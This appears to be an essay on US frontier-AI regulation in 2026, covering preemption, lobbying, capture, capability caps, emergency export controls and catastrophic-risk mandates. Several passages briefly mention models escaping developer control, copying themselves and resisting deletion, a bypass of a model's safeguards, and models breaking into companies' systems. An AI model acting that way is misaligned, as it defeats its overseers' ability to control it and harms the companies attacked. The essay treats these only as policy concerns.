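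Brad Carson, ARI's president, objected that the bill would turn a floor for state laws into a ceiling. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework proposed so far for frontier AI safety, but thinks its preemption makes it harmful on balance as written. Parts of industry also oppose the bill despite its single rulebook, as do civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The SAFE AI Act, by contrast, would let states adopt stronger protections, according to its sponsors in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

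Preemption moves power from the states to the federal government. Tucker's criterion covers material shifts of political power as well as distributional choices, so Congress itself should decide which state laws survive.

### Lobbying and campaign money in 2026

Companies are spending more to influence AI policy. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an investigation by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. Meta spent another $5.9 million, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted $20 million in first-quarter spending by 11 technology companies and their trade associations. Only part of this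 lobbying concerned AI safety, because these companies also lobby on subjects such as competition law.

Campaign spending was larger. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a count of $79 million across 68 seats in Congress. Super PACs are committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the biggest AI network, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another major donor. Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

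The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, puts their combined spending on that race at $21.3 million, while Stan's figures add up to about $23 million. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. In South Carolina, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate, whom her opponent called "Data Center Darline", and she also lost. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

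These results suggest that AI money has limited influence on elections that voters are watching. It may have more influence on the drafting of bills, which few voters follow. In October, Anthropic confirmed that it had shown lawmakers its own draft bill. Under the draft, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Even so, an evaluator who wanted to be hired again would have reason to be lenient. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft put business interests ahead of safety and might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Anthropic replied that the draft reflected policies it had advocated openly since June.

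### Whether insulation prevents capture

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public. Alesina and Tabellini's point about campaign money is a reason to prefer officials who do not run for office, but companies can also influence an insulated agency directly, through its funding and staff.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, thinks the funding arrangements of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, give companies leverage over the agency. It cites a 2022 estimate that company fees pay for 65% of the FDA's work. The FDA negotiates these fees with the industry for five years at a time, then reports back on how it spent them and whether it met its deadlines. It meets with the public much less often than with the industry.

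An AI agency would have fewer companies to charge. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier. If those firms paid equal shares of 65% of the agency's budget, each would supply 6.5% to 13% of the budget. The agency would then depend on the companies instead of on politicians. Congress could avoid this by fixing a compulsory levy in the statute, so that the agency and the companies would have no fees to negotiate.

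It is harder to deal with staff moving between the agency and the companies. An expert who leaves the agency would have few private employers in frontier AI, and would probably have regulated all of them. The agency also needs people who know how the companies build models, and many of those people now work at the companies. Amodei wants independent evaluators embedded in the companies, with access similar to what employees have. They would learn things no outsider could, but would also spend every day with the people they were supposed to check.

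Insulating regulators from ministers may even make industry influence harder to correct, because a minister can't easily remove an official who has become too friendly with the industry. Insulation is safest where officials apply a published test, since outsiders can then compare how they treated different companies. Favouritism is much harder to prove when officials have to choose among groups without a rule.

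### A cap on capability growth

Several companies and researchers now want limits on how fast AI models improve, and the draft SAFE AI Act would let CAISI impose them. Karpf objects to Amodei's role in setting the pace because Anthropic is winning the race (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026). Scientific American reports that sceptics suspected a business strategy when Anthropic called for a pause days after it filed to sell shares. The effect of a rule matters more than the motive behind it, and each design would affect companies differently.

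Suppose officials score models on a capability index, and the best models of three developers score 100, 90 and 60. One kind of cap lets each developer gain 10 points a year. After a year their scores are at most 110, 100 and 70, so the leader can keep its whole lead. Another kind sets a ceiling of 110 for everyone, which lets both rivals catch up completely. The strongest permitted model scores 110 in either case. The ceiling might be somewhat less safe, because three companies could have such a model instead of one, but it would not protect the leader's position.

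In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest that developers might have to use at least 70% of their computing power to run models for outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. That would leave a company with a million chips at most 50,000 for everything else, and one with 100,000 chips at most 5,000. Customers would probably gain from the extra supply, but a new laboratory without customers could not meet the 70% rule without an exemption. Leicht notes that Mark Zuckerberg has suggested moving more of Meta's computing power from research to serving users, and that cynics think Meta is better at that anyway. He also warns that companies could game such limits on computing power fairly easily.

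Lifland and colleagues also propose letting companies use a model for AI research only once it is perhaps nine months old. This would most disadvantage the developer whose newest models were furthest ahead of its old ones. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants speed limits in law, and Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, gives the proposed legal wait as 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading that day, even though it had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Investors may have thought pacing would not hurt the company much, but one morning's trading in a newly listed stock is weak evidence.

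*Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) quotes OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, calling for "evolving limits" on how smart AI becomes relative to people. Such limits might prevent AI from ever becoming far more capable than people, whereas a limit on speed would still allow that eventually. An agency told only to "pace" AI could choose either kind of limit.

In principle, Lifland and colleagues most favor a design that limits risk directly. Only as an illustration, they suggest a limit of 1% existential risk per company per month, where existential risk means human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. If a company stayed exactly at that limit, the risk over a year would be 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%. With five such companies and independent risks, it would be about 45%, so a limit that looks small in a regulation could still allow a large total risk.

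Congress should therefore decide whether to have a cap, whether the cap limits the speed of growth or the final level, and how much risk may remain under it. It should also choose between equal growth and a common ceiling, because otherwise officials would decide whether the leading company kept its lead. For the same reason, Congress should write exemptions for newcomers and any compensation into the statute.

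Officials could then measure capabilities and inspect the companies' computers. Even the capability index would favor some companies over others, since one that gave a lot of weight to coding would stop the best coding company first. Congress could leave the test questions to officials but require them to weight abilities by how dangerous they are, and to publish the index before companies plan the year's training.

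Adjusting the cap is the hardest part to assign. Lifland and colleagues want the government to change the computing quotas as it measures progress, and Altman and Brockman would relax their limits as safety methods improve. The statute could let officials move the cap within a narrow range using a published formula. In an emergency, a minister could make a larger change, but it would lapse after a few weeks unless Congress voted to keep it. New powers for Britain's Financial Policy Committee also lapse unless Parliament approves them.

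## The argument that technology moves too fast for legislatures

Leaving caps, exemptions and compensation to Congress assumes that Congress can decide before the technology has changed again. Scholars call the tendency of technology to change faster than law the pacing problem. (It is separate from the proposals for "pacing the frontier".)

David Collingridge described an early version of this argument in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that a government can easily change the course of a new technology but does not yet know what harm the technology will do. Once the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Gary Marchant, a law professor who co-edited a 2011 book on the pacing problem, added that legislatures, regulators and courts were all getting slower while technology sped up.

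Many supporters of delegation argue that AI changes faster than statutes, and that an outdated rule may miss new dangers or burden harmless models. They conclude that legislatures should leave the rules to agencies, which can revise them faster. John Nay and Troy Paredes of the company Norm Ai make a similar case in *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI’s Frontier*, published in The Regulatory Review. They want agencies to hire AI engineers and update requirements that were written without advanced AI in mind.

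### How fast each institution moves

| Process | Dates | Time |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from proposal to passage | April 2021 to May 2024 | 3 years |
| California's AI safety law SB 53, from introduction to signature | January to September 2025 | under 9 months |
| US workplace safety standards, average | 1981 to 2010 | over 7 years |
| Draft SAFE AI Act, from enactment until most duties apply | not yet law | 18 months |
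| Federal framework for testing AI models, from order to completion | June to August 2026 | 2 months |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 to GPT-5.6, with several versions in between | August 2025 to June 2026 | under 11 months |

AI models do change faster than most statutes. OpenAI released ChatGPT while European lawmakers were debating the AI Act, and the lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models that the first draft lacked. The SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay before most duties begin is also long. If Congress had passed a law with the same delay in December 2024, when OpenAI's strongest released model was o1, most duties would have begun in June 2026, the month OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6.

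But legislatures can be quick. California passed SB 53 the year after its governor vetoed a stricter bill. In 2008, Congress approved a $700 billion bank rescue within two weeks of the Treasury's proposal, even though the House first voted it down. Legislators move fast when they agree that something is urgent, so some of their slowness on AI comes from disagreement, which an agency would also face.

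Agencies are often no faster. The figure for workplace safety standards comes from a 2012 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. The workplace safety regulator is unusually slow, but most US agencies have to publish a draft rule, consider comments and defend the result in court. Their rules also may not last. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, mentions a January 2025 rule on exporting model weights that the Trump administration chose not to enforce. The federal testing framework took only two months, but it was voluntary and unpublished, so officials could skip most of the steps that make rulemaking slow.

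Delegation might not shorten the SAFE AI Act's 18 months by much, because officials would still need time to hire testers and set standards, and companies would still need time to prepare.

How quickly a rule becomes outdated depends on how legislators write it. President Trump's June executive order on AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the attorney general to use existing criminal laws against people who break into computers with AI. Two of those laws, on wire fraud and computer crime, date from 1952 and 1986. They still work because they describe a harm, whereas a rule that names a particular test or amount of computing power becomes outdated much faster.

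Congress could therefore write the harms and the tolerable level of risk into a statute and delegate the tests to an agency. Nay and Paredes likewise accept that a regulator's goals may stay the same when its requirements change. But faster rulemaking would not solve Collingridge's dilemma, since an agency may know as little as a legislature about the harm a new model will do.

### Why speed does not require insulation

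A minister's department can revise a test as quickly as an independent agency, and perhaps more quickly than a commission whose members must vote. The need for speed is therefore a reason to delegate, but not a reason to insulate the regulator from ministers. Insulation is useful when a policy should stay the same, but the pacing problem is that AI policy needs to change often.

An insulated agency with broad powers can act fast, as the Bank of England did when it bought bonds in 2022. But the Bank could move quickly because it already had the powers and could create the money, and a minister with similar powers could also have moved quickly. A member of the president's cabinet made the US government's most abrupt decision on AI in 2026.

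### What the executive did without a statute

In March 2026, the administration asked Congress to legislate on subjects such as child protection and data centres, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*. Senators had introduced a bill on AI standards in February. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 is dated June 2, the day the president signed his executive order.

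The order followed Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. The order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. An earlier draft proposed 90 days. PPC Land reports that the president delayed signing that version after industry objected, and that the public knew of it because Politico obtained a copy.

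The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order does not define the "covered frontier models" to which the framework applies. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The order also states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of AI models.

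Ten days later, on Friday, June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an export-control letter. It required a licence before any foreigner, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could use the company's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government's letter gave no specific details of the danger. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It reviewed the technique and concluded that other public models could find the same minor software flaws without a bypass. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but the government had given it only verbal evidence.

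The legal basis was also new. According to Mayer Brown, the department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. In three earlier advisory opinions, it had held that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, but the letter was based on the department already having that power. Tucker's rule that officials should consult elected representatives before using power in such a new way is meant for independent agencies, but the reason for it applies here too.

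On June 26, Lutnick exempted some trusted partners from the rule on Mythos 5. Four days later, Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the controls. Lutnick explained that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). By then, one of Anthropic's customers had sued.

The administration completed its testing framework in August but did not publish it, and the group Protect Democracy sued to enforce a request for information about it, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). In mid-October, outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026).

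On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. Duball describes it in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* as a continuation of self-regulation, based on internal controls and independent audits. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

A government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, held its first official meeting on October 15. It has 120 days, until mid-February, to work out how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, cites a White House account that attendees did not discuss any new laws or rules.

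On December 3, the task force and the six companies agreed that by the end of the month each company would hire an outside auditor, form an internal team to monitor safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no binding deadline for finishing their work.

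### Who answers for these decisions

| Decision | Who made it | What the public could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president | The full text |
| Which models the order covers | The NSA director | Little, because the testing process is classified |
| Export controls on Anthropic | The commerce secretary | The legal grounds and Anthropic's account of the reason |
| Testing framework | Treasury, defence and homeland security officials | No text by mid-October |
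| September accord | The president and six companies | Four commitments without dates |
| December deadlines | The task force and the same companies | A White House statement on X |

An elected president answers for all the government's decisions here, so those decisions are under more political control than an independent agency's would be. But voters and legislators can judge only what they can see, and this president cannot run again. Congress also never chose the level of risk officials were supposed to enforce.

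The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* shows how secrecy could hide favouritism. Before an election, a president could give his own party early access to a powerful model as a "trusted partner" and refuse it to the other party. The example is hypothetical, and although the think tank is on the left, the danger would be the same under any president.

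Companies may dislike the arrangement too. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that by late June, the administration's changing policies had made some in the industry long for regulation like that of the Biden years.

### Acting quickly under a statute

A legislature can write a trigger into law, which is a condition that automatically brings a duty into force. Federal law already extends unemployment benefits in a state once its unemployment passes a set level. An AI statute could require safeguards as soon as a government test showed that a model could guide a novice through a named step in making a pathogen. Congress could vote years before such a model existed, and the duty could begin the day after the test. Congress could define the ability publicly but keep the test questions secret, so that developers could not train models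 on them. However, a trigger covers only dangers that legislators have foreseen, and a badly chosen test might miss even those.

Congress can also limit its own delays. Under fast-track rules first passed in 1974, it has to vote on a trade agreement within 90 days in session and cannot amend the agreement. An AI agency could send Congress one package of updated rules a year under similar terms, with a vote within 60 days. A year is about how long OpenAI took to move from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6.

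How much control Congress keeps over delegated rules depends largely on what happens if it does nothing. A trade agreement fails without a vote in favour, whereas the lists of military bases to close took effect unless Congress voted against them. If AI rules worked like the base closures, regulators could keep them up to date even when Congress was deadlocked. But the president could veto a resolution blocking a rule, so Congress would need two thirds of each chamber to stop a rule the president wanted. Requiring approval keeps more power with Congress but risks leaving outdated rules in place. Congress could combine the two approaches, letting stricter rules take effect unless it objected and requiring a vote in favour before any rule was relaxed.

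**Expiry dates** would force Congress to return to the subject, and could also limit emergency powers. The Center for American Progress suggests letting the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. With a 14-day limit, Lutnick could have sent the same letter on June 12, but would have needed Congress or a court to extend it past June 26.

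Schuett and colleagues recommend a law with broad principles that become more specific later. Congress could pass such a law quickly because it would have less to agree on. Some requirements could still be specific rules from the start. This approach leaves officials the most discretion, and Schuett and colleagues assume that developers can cope with the uncertainty. They accept that more detailed rules might be better if developers cannot. Anthropic's experience in June is a reason to doubt that developers can cope, because it could not have learned from any published rule that a narrow way around its safeguards could get a model taken off the market.

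Congress could use statutory triggers for dangers it already understands, a yearly fast-track vote to change the tests, and a temporary emergency power for unexpected dangers. Most of these require some delegation, but none requires a mandate as open-ended as "make AI safe."

### Imperfect delegation or none

Supporters of a new agency can reply that critics compare it with a carefully drafted statute that Congress may never pass. While Congress was considering its bills, the executive took a model away from its users on a Friday evening, without a published standard. Even a vague statute could have named the official in charge, required that official to give reasons, and given the company a right to appeal. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a transparent statutory process.

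This is a good answer to people who would prefer no statute. The James Madison Institute argues that CAISI can test models without new legislation, and that any regulatory choke point will become a tool of political power. The worry about choke points is reasonable, but the June letter created one anyway. Just Security expected courts to block a mandatory permit system that lacked plausible statutory backing, but the controls on Anthropic lasted only 18 days, which is too short for most lawsuits to help much.

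But the reply does not justify every statute. A new law would not stop officials from using export controls in the same way unless Congress restricted that power too. A hasty delegation could also last a long time, because legislatures seldom take back powers they have granted. An executive order is easier to revoke. President Trump, for example, revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI on his first day back in office.

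The reply also doesn't require an independent agency, since Congress could demand published standards and reasons while leaving the decision to the commerce secretary. But the June episode suggests that the testers should be independent. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* found it hard to tell whether the government was worried about safety or wanted to crush a company it disliked. If independent testers had published their view of the flaw in Fable's safeguards, outsiders could have judged whether it was serious enough to justify Lutnick's decision.

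## Limiting a regulator to named catastrophic risks

To prevent officials from taking a model off the market on unpublished grounds, the statute has to state the grounds. An enumerated mandate does this by limiting the regulator to named dangers. Most American proposals name biological weapons, major cyberattacks and loss of control, in which an AI system escapes its developer's control. Other laws and agencies would deal with jobs, copyright, discrimination and children's use of chatbots.

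### What a list improves

A regulator told only to make AI safe has to decide what safety includes. Limiting it to three named dangers removes that decision and leaves it no authority to hold back a model because the model might put translators out of work. The limit also keeps officials out of some of the largest distributive disputes about AI, such as how much developers should pay the authors whose books they train on.

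There is wide agreement on the three dangers. Roll Call reports that Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft Great American AI Act for its focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control, although he opposed its limits on state laws. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue". Groups as different as Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies signed the September letter from ARI and others, which called binding standards for advanced AI the minimum and mentioned chatbot safety for children as a further measure. These people and groups disagree mostly about what the government may do to prevent the dangers, and whether states may do more.

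A list helps less with monitoring, since outsiders still cannot see the catastrophes a regulator prevents, but it does let them ask about each danger separately. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposed that developers publish an assessment of each listed risk at least every six months. Someone who reads only the public version should be able to judge the level of risk about as well as someone who has seen the full version.

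A list of named risks also doesn't specify how much risk is tolerable, so somebody still has to decide how small the chance of an AI-assisted biological attack must be.

### The laws and bills, from narrow to broad

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are already law. The other texts in the table are federal proposals from 2026.

| Text | What triggers it | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
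| Anthropic's leaked draft | A foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control | Ask a federal court to block the model |
| SB 53 | A "foreseeable and material risk" of harm on the same scale in a single incident, from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime by an unsupervised model, or a model evading control | Require safety plans and incident reports, and seek fines |
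| RAISE Act | Close to California's definition | Much the same, with faster incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), July version | Catastrophic risk that a model's expected benefits do not outweigh | Require licensed private verifiers to assess large developers |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | A dangerous model, with no binding federal safety standards | Require evaluations and block the model |
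| MONITOR Act | The release of any advanced model | Refuse approval |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Failure to meet federal standards, or an unacceptable danger | Block release, place evaluators inside companies and limit the growth of capabilities |

The details of Anthropic's draft come from press accounts of a text that Politico published, including *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The word "imminent" makes the draft's trigger the narrowest. The difference from California's SB 53 makes sense because SB 53's definition determines what a developer must plan for, while Anthropic's determines when the government may stop a model, and the stronger power should require more evidence.

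The state laws are deliberately modest. After California's governor vetoed SB 1047, state bills shifted from liability towards transparency (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it noted that the bill would formalise practices many frontier developers already followed. Neither state law requires official approval before a release, so a mistake in the list of risks would do limited damage.

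Small differences in wording can change which harms a law covers. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, found that both state laws count only harm from a "single incident", while the June federal draft behind the FRONTIER Act had no such limit. If AI agents attacked 100 small hospitals one after another, and each attack contributed to two deaths, the total would be 200, but no single attack would come near the threshold of 50. California's wording also covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so an attack that a hacker directed step by step might not count.

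The three bills before Congress in December 2026 would give the government much more power. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime. The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models before developers used them, even internally, while the other two bills rely on independent organisations for testing. The SAFE AI Act's most ambitious clause would let CAISI require developers to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". CAISI could also require specified levels of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

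### How the texts score

Tucker's criteria suggest four questions about each text. The ratings are rough judgements, and "agreement" means political support for the text as a whole.

| Text | Clear objective | Monitorability | Agreement | Distributive reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Medium: named harms, no tolerable level | High for duties, low for risk | High: later drafts borrow from them | Small |
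| Anthropic's draft | Medium: clear limits on blocking, no safety standard | Medium: officials argue each case in court | Low | Small |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Low: an open-ended weighing of benefits and risks | Medium: depends on the verifiers | Fairly high: sponsors from both parties | Medium |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Low: no binding standards | Medium | Medium: no Republican co-leader | Medium |
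| MONITOR Act | Depends on the test for approval | High for decisions, low for whether they were right | Low so far | Large |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Medium: clear once officials write the standards | Medium to high: officials test models themselves | Medium: one Republican among three sponsors | Very large |

No text does well on everything, and the texts with the smallest distributive reach also give the government the least power. The last column depends more on what officials may do than on which dangers the statute names. Even if a regulator limited the growth of every leading company's models solely to prevent loss of control, its choice of limit would affect which company stayed ahead. Congress would therefore have to list the regulator's powers as well as the dangers to keep large distributive choices away from officials.

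The FRONTIER Act's history shows how agreement on a bill can depend on its scope. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan took the frontier safety provisions out of a 269-page draft and introduced them as a separate bill on July 23, seven weeks after publishing the draft. The bill had four cosponsors from both parties. Trahan's revised version is more demanding, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

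### Where the threshold comes from

Thresholds of deaths and damage separate catastrophes from ordinary accidents, but the choice of 50 doesn't follow from any theory. SB 1047 set its damage threshold at $500 million, and the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, calls the thresholds a compromise between people worried about AI, who wanted them lower, and industry, which wanted them higher.

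TechSpot joked in *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) that 49 deaths and $999 million in damage apparently wouldn't be a problem. Any cut-off excludes cases just below it, and companies would still face ordinary liability for smaller disasters under the draft. A more troubling problem is that a fixed threshold treats a disaster just above it the same as one a thousand times larger.

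Suppose that halting a model for two weeks costs its developer and users $500 million, and would certainly prevent any disaster the model would otherwise cause. The halt is worthwhile if the chance of disaster exceeds 50% for a disaster that would do $1 billion in damage, or 1 in 2,000 for one that would do $1 trillion. A court that required the same probability in both cases would act too readily in the first or far too late in the second. The July FRONTIER Act's weighing of benefits and risks adjusts for the size of the disaster, but only by leaving all the estimates to verifiers and officials.

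An official who wants to block a model also has to predict harm and attribute it to the model. If there is a 20% chance that a capable group attempts a biological attack next year, and the model's help would raise the attack's chance of success from 2% to 5%, the model adds 0.6 percentage points to the chance of a successful attack (0.20 × 0.03). But if the chance of an attempt and the model's effect could each be three times higher or lower, the increase could be anywhere from about 0.07 to 5.4 points. Two honest experts could therefore disagree about whether the model would "materially contribute" to a catastrophe.

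Legislators can avoid much of this by tying the statutory trigger to what a model can do. They would still have to forecast deaths and damage to decide which abilities to list, but they would do so once, in public, and officials would only have to test whether a model had a listed ability.

### Dangers outside the list

Even a carefully chosen list will omit something. California's law covers both biological and chemical weapons, but Anthropic's draft, as reported, leaves out chemical ones, so a model that helped someone make a nerve agent might not meet the draft's test for blocking.

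Some new dangers are hard to classify. Hashim and colleagues report that in early December 2026 the NSA called for immediate upgrades to cryptographic standards after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed weaknesses their models had found. Someone could use such a weakness in many cyberattacks, but finding it is not itself an attack. A regulator whose mandate covered only attacks would have to decide whether it could act before anyone used the weakness.

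Slow harms are different because no single incident would mark the point at which they became a catastrophe. For example, AI might gradually put a great deal of economic power in the hands of a few companies, or leave officials so dependent on AI advice that they could no longer check it. Such harms are serious, but they should be left to elected legislators rather than added to a catastrophe regulator's list, because people disagree much more about them and any remedy would involve large distributive choices.

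This division of labour works only if someone else has the power to act on what the list omits. Hashim objects that Anthropic's draft would override state laws on frontier AI without ever letting the Commerce Department set standards for a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. None of the three bills of December 2026 would override stronger state laws, so under any of them California could respond to a danger that Congress had missed. A narrow federal mandate therefore carries much less risk when states can set stricter rules.

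### When "imminent" comes too late

Suppose a developer plans to publish the weights of a model that could help a novice make a pathogen. Officials know of nobody planning an attack, so a court might find no imminent danger. The developer publishes the weights, and six months later officials discover a plot. The danger is now imminent, but thousands of people have the model and no court can recall the copies.

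American workplace safety law has a better definition of imminent danger. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, a danger is imminent if it could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious injury immediately, or before the ordinary enforcement process could remove it. Applied to AI, the second condition would cover the release of a dangerous model's weights even if the attack itself was years away, because no later enforcement could undo the release.

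An imminence test also does less harm when it is only one of several grounds for action. In a statement from her office, Representative Sara Jacobs described the SAFE AI Act's emergency power as one for models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". The bill would also require models to meet federal standards in ordinary times, so officials would not have to wait for an emergency to act. Anthropic's draft has no such standards, which makes the meaning of "imminent" far more important.

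### The dispute over Anthropic's draft

Under the leaked draft, an independent evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department would then have to make its own case to a federal court in Washington. Hashim reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

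Critics also doubted that the evaluators would find much. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Mowshowitz adds that an evaluator chosen by the developer might be the government's only source of information from inside the company. If so, evidence would seldom reach a court, and the strictness of the legal test would hardly matter.

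A spokesperson told reporters that the draft represented the proposals in Anthropic's framework, but the framework is broader in several ways. It lists a fourth danger, automated research that could make the other three worse. It also suggests that an agency could act when an independent evaluation finds a significant risk of catastrophe, whether or not the risk is imminent. It recommends considering licences for evaluators, and random assignment of the best ones to developers in high-stakes cases. Hashim accepts that the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some respects, including on company security and automated AI research.

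Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics on social media in a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces. Cimino said the draft did not include everything the company wants in law. He said its wording on state laws needed revision, partly to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He added that the thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them. He wanted courts to act quickly on blocking in an emergency but also to apply a meaningful standard, because the government could abuse such a substantial power.

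Anthropic has good reason to worry about abuse after the commerce secretary's June letter forced it to switch off two models. One of several optional safeguards in its framework would let an agency act only on specific violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant risk, and not on its own assessment of risk. Outsiders could check whether those violations had occurred, and a president would find it harder to punish a company they disliked. Mowshowitz thinks the fear of abuse led Anthropic to put its business interests first. He thinks officials should be able to take a model down immediately and argue about it afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI are permanent.

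These positions are easier to reconcile than they seem in the argument. The framework mentions provisional remedies for imminent risks. These remedies would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld them. The government could then act before proving its case, but it would have to prove it to keep a model off the market for long.

The draft's effect on the government's existing powers is less clear. Cimino said it would not replace export controls or other national security authorities. But according to TechSpot, the draft would have stopped any other department or agency from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. Legislators who want a statute's list of risks to be the only grounds for stopping a model have to write that into the statute and name the powers it displaces. Otherwise officials who cannot meet the statute's test will use an older law with a looser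 test.

### How a narrow mandate grows

Mandate creep, the gradual expansion of an agency's work beyond its original purpose, can happen without a change to the statute. In 2007 the US Supreme Court held that greenhouse gases fit the Clean Air Act's broad definition of an air pollutant, although Congress wrote the law mainly to address smog and other local pollution. The Commerce Department's June letter likewise stretched export law to cover an AI model. Officials may have good reasons for such readings, but voters don't get to decide whether they want the larger mandate.

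"Loss of control" is the named risk that is easiest to stretch. It could mean a model that copies itself to outside computers and resists deletion, or a coding assistant that deletes a file its user wanted to keep. The summer's incidents, in which models broke into real companies' systems, fall between the two. They killed nobody, so an official who wanted to act on them would have to argue that they were evidence of a much larger risk. A high threshold makes that argument harder to win, which helps keep the regulator from expanding its remit, but it also delays action if the argument is right.

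Legislators can also expand a mandate by adding an item that is not itself a harm, such as faster AI research, which could make every other danger arrive sooner. Anthropic's framework limits this item to research in key areas that could accelerate or amplify the other listed risks. Without that limit, almost any improvement in AI would fall within the regulator's remit, and a narrow mandate to prevent disasters would become a mandate to manage the pace of the whole industry. If Congress wants regulators to have that broader power, it should grant it explicitly.

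### Who may add a danger

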